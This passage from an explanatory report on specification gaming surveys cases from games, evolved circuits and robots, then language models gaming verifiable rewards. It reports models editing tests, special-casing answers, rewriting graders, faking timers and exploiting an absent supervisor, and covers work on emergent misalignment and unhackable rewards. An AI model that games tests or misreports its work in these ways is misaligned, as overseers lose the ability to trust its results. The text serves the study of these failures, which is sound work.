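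*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect in GRPO is "not very significant", because right and wrong answers generally balance each other within a training step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm, where right answers dominate the updates and the model's answers get shorter. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) finds that GRPO gave shorter answers than DAPO, an algorithm that weights every token in a group equally. These results don't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues. The same division shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones, so its effect on average length depends on how often the model is right.

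### Goals and collisions

A real counterpart to the delivery robot's own reward is harder to find. *AI Safety Approach for Minimizing Collisions in Autonomous Navigation* (Abdulghani, Abdulghani and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest candidate. It reports a "goal collision ratio" of 64% in a simulated robot study, but the ratio wasn't the agent's reward, and the paper doesn't describe any gaming.

The agent moved around a crowded virtual yard built in the Unity game engine. It had to find a box and push it to a marked area without hitting walls or people. It was penalised for collisions and got an extra reward for exploring new places. The researchers trained four versions with different network sizes and training times, ran each for 30 minutes, and compared them using

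ratio = G / (G + C + 0.001)

The researchers state that the agent didn't know this value.

| Model | Goals | Collisions | Ratio calculated from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 81 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 94 | 134 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 101 | 57 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 73 | 52 | 0.58 |

The abstract reports the 64% alongside a fall in collisions from 134 to 52, but the 64% is from model 3 and the 52 is from model 4, which reached far fewer goals. The paper also gives model 4's ratio as 0.60, which doesn't match its counts, though the models rank in the same order with either value.

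This formula has one clear advantage over goals divided by collisions: it never exceeds 1. A shift with one goal and no collisions scores 0.999 instead of infinity. But when there are collisions, it ranks policies in almost exactly the same order as the plain ratio. At their expected figures, the timid delivery robot scores 0.95, the brisk one 0.91 and the reckless one 0.83. If Abdulghani and colleagues had trained an agent on this ratio, it would have had the same incentive to make only the safest trips.

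Using the ratio to choose among four finished models is much less risky than training on it, because none of them had learned to exploit it. But the choice still implies a judgement about how bad collisions are. Model 3 reached 28 more goals than model 4 and had five more collisions, so it is the better model only if avoiding one collision is worth less than 5.6 goals. That may be reasonable for bumping into a wall, but it may not be for hitting a person, and some of the obstacles in this yard were people.

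## What do the catalogues of specification gaming show?

Most known cases of specification gaming come from games, simulated robots and evolutionary algorithms, and researchers used to share them mainly by word of mouth. Three public collections now record many of these cases and are the best source for the variety of exploits, though each has its own rules for which cases to include.

### The three collections

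*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score candidate designs with a formula called a fitness function, then make the next generation from altered copies of the best. The fitness function does the same job as a reward, and candidates can game it in the same ways. The organisers sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand. The organisers selected for surprise rather than gaming, so some anecdotes are about flawed fitness functions or exploited bugs, while others are about designs that were better than expected or resembled something in nature.

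Victoria Krakovna's public list covers only specification gaming. She started it in 2018 with about 30 cases. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and she checks that it fits the definition and isn't just a surprising solution. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 cases in April 2020, and AI Impacts' undated *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* gives a figure of over 70. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list with nothing later than 2021, has 62 entries, with sources ranging from journal articles to YouTube videos and a comment on the website Hacker News.

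*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, extends the 2018 collection to the whole of machine learning. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are three of its six authors. It contains 26 accounts of work by over 100 researchers. It concentrates on behaviour that surprised researchers who were studying something else, and mostly leaves out tests staged to see whether a model would deceive or manipulate people. Ten of the accounts come from public sources such as interviews and blog posts. The other sixteen are new, though not all of them describe new cases. One is about a program that turned aerial photos into maps and back again. It hid details of each photo in the map as faint noise, which let it restore them later. A 2017 paper had reported this case, and it was already on Krakovna's list.

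Adding up the three totals would count many cases twice. In the 62-entry copy, 14 entries credit Lehman and colleagues, and at least six of the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way* are also on the list. *AI Finds A Way* also includes successes that are not gaming, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

### When the reward was at fault

CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, is probably the best-known case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game's own score. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would go with racing well.

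The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally. Like the agents that rode a bicycle in circles or let enemy shields regrow, it could collect the same reward repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* adds that the agent probably wouldn't have circled forever on a course with no lagoon or with its targets in other places. Someone who read only the scoring rules could easily have missed the problem.

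NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game from 1987. To win, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. An agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, because it would almost never win. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. *AI Finds A Way* reports that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of going deeper.

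OpenAI's post on CoastRunners suggested human feedback as one way to avoid such problems. In 2017, researchers tried this with a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. A person repeatedly watched two short clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the algorithm learned a reward function from these choices. But the person saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

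Clips with the gripper in that position did well in the comparisons, so training made the position more common. The agent didn't need any notion of a viewer for this to happen, though people often describe the gripper as deceptive.

### When the environment was at fault

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable walls, boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them, and the hiders had a head start. At first the space had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalized agents for leaving it.

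The teams then developed strategies like those the researchers had hoped for. Hiders blocked doorways with boxes, and seekers used ramps to get over walls. But some later strategies depended on flaws in the physics software. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach.

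Another case comes from the same StarCraft II battles as the regrowing shields. Jakob Foerster, who worked on the project, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that rewards were rising in early experiments and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over the units. The researchers changed the boundary rules to prevent this.

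*AI Finds A Way* says it would have classed this as a flawed reward if the researchers had fixed it with a penalty. How it classifies a behaviour therefore depends partly on how people chose to fix it.

The evolved radio is just as hard to classify. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The algorithm connected real hardware components through programmable switches. The researchers deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the timing in such a circuit. The fitness function rewarded producing any signal, getting close to 25,000 cycles per second, and keeping the frequency steady.

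One circuit scored almost perfectly, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. *AI Finds A Way* classifies this case under the environment, because the circuit relied on something in the room that the researchers hadn't considered. But the fitness function was also at fault, because it rewarded amplified noise and measured steadiness over only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. A longer measurement might have exposed the receiver.

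### The Roomba that drove backwards

The known case most similar to the delivery robot is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network, rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, hoping it would learn to steer around obstacles. According to the owner, it learned to drive backwards instead, because it had no bumpers on the back.

The story comes from a tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the tweet and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on, but gives no paper, video or code. Neither of the other collections includes it. The story is plausible, but the only evidence is one person's account, and the quoted tweet gives no figures for how often the robot hit things in either direction.

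The list also includes a better-documented case of a robot going backwards, from a 2004 paper by Vamplew. The Lego robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. It alternated left and right turns to reverse along a straight section instead of following the track around a bend.

The Roomba's reward was a linear penalty, and a better penalty rate wouldn't have helped. Suppose the delivery robot also has bumpers only at the front. Driving forwards, it makes 40 deliveries and has 4 collisions, all detected. Driving backwards is slower, so it makes 30 deliveries, and it has 10 collisions, all undetected. With a penalty of p per collision, driving forwards earns 40 − 4p and driving backwards earns 30, so the robot reverses whenever p is above 2.5. A designer who noticed the damage and raised the penalty would only strengthen the incentive to drive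 backwards. The robot needs a rear bumper, or the warehouse needs some other way to count collisions.

### Thresholds, conditions and ratios in the list

The table counts how often these forms of reward appear in the 62-entry copy, based only on each entry's description of its scoring. An entry counts as a threshold if the score depends on whether a measured quantity passes a limit, and as another condition if it depends on some other yes-or-no fact, such as winning a game. Points for each event, like those in CoastRunners, don't count as a condition. An entry counts as a ratio only if the agent can change the denominator.

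| Kind of score | Entries | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 | Lego block; programs that hid their copying speed |
| Other condition | 9 | Bicycle; sliding a block to a target; war-game fleet; football; line-following robot; two program repairs; strategy game; wall sensor |
| Ratio | 0 | None |
| Something else, or unclear | 51 | CoastRunners, the Roomba and others |

Nine is the count on a strict reading. It would roughly double if it included every game an agent can win or lose and every task it can complete or fail.

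The program repairs closely resemble the parked robot, which earned its bonus by doing nothing. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty software and scores each attempt by the number of tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which is never out of order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

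The hidden copying speeds come from an experiment by Charles Ofria on small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop the programs from getting faster, his system tested each mutated program separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

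Ofria then varied the inputs, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

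*AI Finds A Way* has a more recent case of a conditional reward, again from NetHack. Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent the task of reaching the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The reward function checked whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, far better than earlier methods, but it never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations in which every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance. Often a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the agent got its reward.

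The list contains no ratio rewards, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because the copy has nothing later than 2021 and the false speed-ups in GPU kernels date from 2025. None of the 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way* describes a ratio reward either. The closest example in the collections is from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Some instead grew tall and rigid and reached a high speed by falling over. But every creature had the same ten seconds, so none could improve its score by shrinking the denominator.

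### How far anecdotes can be trusted

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an agent can game a particular reward, and the collections show many ways of doing it. They can't show how often it happens, because estimating a rate would require knowing how many agents trained on similar rewards without gaming them, and none of the collections records that. For example, OpenAI doesn't say in its post how many agents it trained on CoastRunners or how many of them found the lagoon. Measuring the rate requires controlled studies that train many agents on the same reward.

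Striking cases are also more likely to reach a collection. Lehman and colleagues call theirs a "greatest hits" selection, and the call for *AI Finds A Way* asked for surprising stories, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Krakovna's list may have grown partly because more people knew where to send their cases. But Lehman and colleagues also explain that most such stories are never published, because researchers tend to treat the results as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on. The typical case is therefore probably less dramatic than those in the collections, and gaming may well be more common than they suggest.

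Whether a behaviour counts as gaming can also depend on what people decide afterwards. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how a DeepMind team trained a controller for the magnetic coils of an experimental fusion reactor in Switzerland. The controller amazed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that it had found a new strategy and asked the team not to use it again. Nobody had thought to forbid those coils, because no human engineer would have used them that way. *AI Finds A Way* groups this case with scientific discoveries rather than reward hacking. With language models, Krakovna told AI Impacts, it can also be a judgment call whether a model has gamed its task or just failed at it.

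Details also change in the retelling. OpenAI says that its CoastRunners agent trained on the game's own score, through software called Universe. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, and *AI Finds A Way* calls CoastRunners an Atari game. The central event is the same in all three, but a designer who wants to learn from it needs to know whether the faulty reward came with the game or the researchers added it to speed up learning.

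The anecdotes are more convincing when different methods arrive at the same exploit. Sims's falling creatures came from an evolutionary algorithm. The list also includes a reinforcement learning agent from 2018 that could redesign its own body. It grew extremely long legs and fell forward to reach its goal. The two experiments were 24 years apart and used different algorithms, so the exploit is unlikely to be a quirk of either algorithm.

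## What happens when language models are rewarded for passing a test?

GenProg passed its sorting tests by making the program return an empty list. AI companies now train language models in a similar way. The model writes a program or answers a maths problem, a computer checks the result, and the model earns a reward if the check passes. This is a conditional reward for passing the check, which is not quite the same as doing the task.

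### Verifiable rewards

The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024) along with this formula:

reward = α if the answer is correct, otherwise 0

Here α is a fixed positive number, and "correct" means a checking program accepted the answer. For a maths problem, the program might compare the model's final answer with a stored one. For code, it usually runs unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected values.

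*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this kind of training as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, every step before the last earns zero. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a training loop in which the model writes several answers to each question, as in GRPO, and a checker scores each answer 1 or 0.

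Rewarding a model for passing a test avoids the need to train a second model to judge the answers, so a judge's errors can't mislead the training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the only remaining way to fail is for the model to find answers that pass the check without being correct. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) goes further and calls these rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy". That description is reasonable when a separate program compares one number with another, but much less so when the model can run commands on the computer that holds the tests.

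Even a test that nobody can tamper with covers only part of the task. Suppose the model has to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and the tests use the inputs 7, 10 and 13. A function that returns true for every odd number and false for every even one would pass, and so would one that stores the expected answers for those three inputs.

Training can push hardest towards such tricks on the problems that the model can't solve. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and GRPO compares them. If four pass, each of the four gets an advantage of +1, whether it solved the problem or tricked the check. If the problem is too hard and only a trick passes, the trick gets about +2.6. The seven genuine attempts all get the same negative advantage, however close they came to a correct answer. Similarly, the delivery robot took its risky shortcut because a careful trip that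 fell one parcel short earned no more than a collision.

### How models pass without doing the work

Listing the expected answers is called special-casing. Models have also altered the scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, replaced part of the grading software so that every answer got full marks. A third method is to copy a stored answer. When METR asked o3 for a fast GPU kernel, it wrote a program that found and returned the correct result, which the scoring system had already calculated. The program also interfered with the timer, so the kernel appeared to take almost no time.

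Some exploits pass unmodified tests by moving the missing work somewhere the tests don't check. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two models on coding tasks with loopholes. When the task was to write a compression program, the models' solution saved the uncompressed data in a separate file and returned a short string as the "compressed" version. To decompress it, the program read the original data back from the file.

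### How often METR has seen it

METR tests models on software and AI research tasks. Its 2025 post reported that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on a collection of tasks called HCAST. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on another collection, RE-Bench, and happened in every run of one RE-Bench task. METR suggests the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

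The true rates may be higher. METR looked for gaming by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another language model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on an earlier model's runs, each missed cases that the other caught.

Some runs are also hard to classify. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as gaming because the model seemed to have learned the habit in training, but acknowledged that trying to read nonexistent answers may not be cheating.

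A year later, such decisions could change a headline result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

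| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those runs as failures could underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

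### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of these judgement calls by building tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. They had a language model alter the tests in two existing benchmarks. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as a count of three when the correct count is two. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results from the same code. They instructed the model being tested to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so the ideal score is zero and any pass means that the model has broken the specification.

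Each version has 103 programming-competition problems and 349 repairs to real software. For the repairs, Zhong and colleagues threw out any altered tests that the original correct solution could still pass. They couldn't check the competition problems this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repairs but only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems. The rates also depended heavily on the instructions, as these results from the conflicting version show.

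| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | Implement the specification; don't modify the tests | Over 85% | Over 85% |
| Competition problems | Also stop and explain if the tests are flawed | 1% | 33% |
| Software repairs | Similar strict wording | 54% | 49% |
| Software repairs | Strict wording, with a way to quit and ask for human help | 9% | 12% |

The option to quit helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, which had passed 50% of the conflicting repairs under the strict wording. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, despite the instruction not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including special-casing, objects that registered as equal to whatever the test compared them with, and code that counted its calls to give a different answer the second time.

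Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of their performance on those tasks. This stopped the models from editing the tests but not from special-casing them.

When models could see which tests had failed and try again, their average cheating rate on conflicting repairs rose from 33% to 38%. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of harder ones, perhaps because even cheating in a large codebase requires understanding some of it.

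A cheating solution can also look legitimate. In one repair, the task was to stop using some outdated settings, but the altered test required the code to prefer one of them. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, an earlier model checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Models checking for cheating caught 86–89% of it on the competition problems but only 42–65% on the repairs.

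### Whether training causes it

ImpossibleBench measures finished models, so it can't show where in training they learned to do this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning, including verifiable rewards on maths and code.

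Five of the eight settings involve no coding. One effectively uses a threshold reward. The model has to record the day's sales, but the valid sales fall short of its quota, so it can reach the quota only by logging an invalid one. In another, a customer-service model is supposed to send every customer a link to rate it. An average rating is the total score divided by the number of ratings, so the model can raise it by not sending the link to angry customers, much as the timid robot raises its ratio by skipping risky trips.

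In all four pairs, the model with the extra training gamed more often, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two reasoning models. Averaged over settings, the increase was 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others. We would expect this pattern if models pick up the behaviour from coding tasks during training. But part of the increase may come from greater ability, because some of the earlier models struggled to make enough progress in the more complicated settings to game them.

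In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) followed the change during training. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games, into text and used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, to play some of them. Each game gives the agent an observed reward and keeps a hidden score for what the designer wanted.

One game, Boat Race, resembles CoastRunners. The agent is supposed to drive laps and earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Before training, every model averaged below −20 on both observed reward and hidden score. After training, the two larger models had an observed reward of about +22 and a hidden score near 0. They had learned to step back and forth onto a single arrow.

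Çağatan and Zhao's figures suggest that the trained models never learned to drive laps because laps earned little extra reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, drove proper laps without any training on the game and had a hidden score of 48, but its observed reward was only 24. Discovering laps would therefore have earned the trained models about two extra points, so training would have favored laps only weakly. This explanation is simpler than the one Çağatan and Zhao give, which is an exploration failure in which the model settles on the first thing that works and never tries a lap.

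Another game, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score subtracts the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. The largest trained model reached an observed reward of about +40 and a hidden score of about +25. Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt that encouraged the model to explore, which delayed its use of the shortcut but didn't prevent it. The shortcut earns the most reward when the supervisor is away, so more exploration makes the model more likely to find it.

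The researchers also tested larger models without training them, and some of those models went back and forth in Boat Race too. This is weaker evidence of gaming, because the prompts didn't mention laps or rewards. When they told one of them, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

### Whether it spreads to other misbehaviour

Most of these exploits are a nuisance, and METR notes that they often produce programs that fail in obvious ways. Learning to game tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere, which would be more serious. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, the study taught models about possible exploits through specially written documents, then trained them on Anthropic's real coding environments.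 The models that learned to game the tests went on to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share their developers' aims.

Yudelson and Ivanov list three remedies that worked in that study: preventing the gaming, adding varied safety training based on human feedback, and telling the model during training that the exploit was allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. The idea is that a model rewarded for a forbidden exploit may also learn to disobey, so permitting the exploit keeps the model from learning more than the exploit itself.

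Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the models and training environments belong to Anthropic. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute, using four open models and a set of programming problems with three loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them in most training runs. In the other version, the models learned about the loopholes only from about 70,000 artificial documents, and two of the four learned to exploit them.

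The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. Averaged over several tests, the models that had learned from the documents and then gamed the problems misbehaved 6–13% of the time. Much of that came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65% for one model. For two of the four models, reading the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misbehaviour in this version may not have come from being rewarded for gaming.

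Golechha and colleagues also tried six versions of the instructions on one model, from forbidding the exploits to asking for them. The model learned the exploits under all six, and fastest when the instructions encouraged them. The instructions had some effect on other misbehaviour, but it was less clear than in Anthropic's results. Permission prompts may therefore limit the spread from gaming to other misbehaviour in some training setups, but they don't stop the gaming.

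Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, without using any documents. Both models found exploits by trial and error. After training, they cheated more often on ImpossibleBench and other unfamiliar tests. But their misbehaviour rates were about zero on the six misbehaviour tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

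The researchers then tried to provoke the spread with the opposite of a permission prompt: partway through training, they began telling the model that gaming would be terrible and that it must never do it. Gaming dropped briefly and then returned, because it still earned more reward, and other misbehaviour hardly changed. Both models do misbehave more widely after being trained to imitate insecure code, so they aren't immune to such a spread. The results may differ from those of the other studies because the documents taught the models there to associate gaming with being a bad character, or because Yudelson and Ivanov's training was too short. Nobody has yet run the comparison needed to test these explanations.

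### Competing explanations

The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of boat races, so, as METR points out, it couldn't have known that its designers wanted something else. Current models can often describe what the user wanted. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast kernel fitted the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model considered the user's intention while writing the program. Better evidence comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS model, which often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it started. Their Kimi model never did this, though it also gamed the tests.

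The most directly supported explanation is that training rewarded the behaviour. Models receive no reward for their scores in METR's evaluations, so METR treats gaming there as a habit carried over from training. The comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning fit this explanation, as does o3's search for answer files that didn't exist. But the explanation doesn't specify exactly what the models learned.

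Ambiguous instructions probably explain some cases. The loosest wording in ImpossibleBench told the model to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so a model that chose the tests was arguably doing what it was told. Clearer wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the competition problems. On some of METR's tasks, o3 consistently said that its exploit was what the user wanted, and it may have treated those tasks as puzzles in which any solution counts.

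Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on over 85% of the conflicting competition problems when the instructions no longer asked them to pass the tests, and on about half of the repairs under the strict wording. METR also added instructions to one task, including one not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The added instructions made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to game the task in 14 of the 20 runs.

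Results like these have led some researchers to suspect that the models now optimize for the score itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found slightly more gaming when they let models reason at greater length, which would make sense if the models were reasoning about how to score well. But the difference was within the margin of error for three of the six models, and every model gamed less in at least one setting.

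Yudelson and Ivanov's models mostly didn't look for loopholes in unfamiliar places, which a model aiming at the score should do. In one maze task, the models could find the file containing the reward function. They usually didn't look for it, but the few times a model opened the file, it exploited the reward function successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. They can't rule out that longer training would produce such a drive.

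## Can any proxy reward be proof against gaming?

Researchers fixed many of the exploits described so far by changing a reward after an agent had gamed it. Starting with a proxy reward that no agent could game would be better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the agent can use any policy, a useful proxy is impossible to game only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

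### Unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some policy B has a higher expected return than some policy A under one reward but a lower expected return under the other. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that raises its expected proxy return can never lower its true return. The agent may still raise one return while the other stays the same.

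Suppose the delivery robot's true reward is G − 5 × C, but the designer guesses slightly wrong and trains it with a penalty of 6 per collision.

| Policy | True return (penalty 5) | Proxy return (penalty 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Timid | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Brisk | 20 | 16 |
| Reckless | 0 | −12 |

If these are the only policies, the proxy is unhackable. It ranks parked above reckless, which the true reward treats as equal, but it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two policies. Any penalty between about 4.9 and 9.7 would also make the proxy unhackable.

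A real robot has more options, such as driving briskly on one shift in four, chosen at random, and recklessly on the others. This mixture averages 55 goals and 10 collisions, for a true return of 5 and a proxy return of −5. Switching from it to the timid policy raises the proxy return by 6.4 and lowers the true return by 3.5.

The same method works for almost any pair of rewards. Brisk is the best of the four policies under both rewards, and reckless is the worst or joint worst. In a mixture of the two, both returns rise steadily from the lowest value to the highest as the share of brisk shifts rises from 0% to 100%. Timid has the same true return as a mixture with 7.5% brisk shifts, and the same proxy return as one with 48%. Any mixture between these two has a higher true return than timid but a lower proxy return. A proxy avoids this problem only if the two percentages are equal for every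 policy, and then it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

### Visit counts and the theorem

The mixing argument assumes that the robot can pick a policy at the start of a shift and keep to it. Many agents choose each action from fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, and mixing those probabilities has a different effect. In a corridor, an agent that picks left or right once will reach an end, while one that picks again at every step may wander in the middle.

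To cover these agents, Skalse and colleagues use visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the number of times it is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted if the task uses discounting. The expected return is then

return = sum over all states and actions of (reward × visit count)

This sum is linear in the visit counts, so one more expected visit always adds the same amount, whatever the other counts are. For the delivery robot, only deliveries and collisions have a non-zero reward, so the sum reduces to G − 5 × C.

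We can treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. A reward then corresponds to the direction in which the return rises fastest, and points with the same return lie on a flat surface at right angles to that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, their surfaces cross, and in a wedge between them one return is higher and the other is lower. With a true collision penalty of 5 and a proxy penalty of 6, the wedge contains every change that gives up between 5 and 6 deliveries for each collision avoided. Giving up 5.5 deliveries to avoid one collision, for example, raises the proxy return by 0.5 and lowers the true return by 0.5.

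Even if the wedge is thin, an agent that can adjust all its action probabilities slightly will have some policy inside it. The theorem therefore applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all its small variations. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same return, they must rank the policies in the set in the same order.

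The paper's abstract leaves out this last possibility and says that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The body of the paper includes it, and it matters in practice because a designer can multiply a reward by 10 or add potential-based shaping without changing how the reward ranks policies, so neither change makes it hackable.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for nearly deterministic policies. But the loss in true return can be small. A robot that is brisk on 90% of shifts and reckless on the rest has a true return of 18 and a proxy return of 13.2. One that is brisk on 88% and timid on the rest has a true return of 17.8 and a proxy return of 14.2. Switching from the first policy to the second counts as hacking under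 the definition, although it lowers the true return by only 0.2.

### When the agent has only a few policies

The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of them have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that isn't constant and ranks the policies differently. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually turn the true reward towards its opposite, avoiding constant rewards on the way, and stop as soon as two policies that were unequal become tied. This tie changes the ranking without reversing the order of any two policies.

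One example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if their total value is no more than that of any single room it includes.

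This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can clean the attic on half of all days, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable too. Doing only that has a true return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, so the policy with the higher proxy return has the lower true return.

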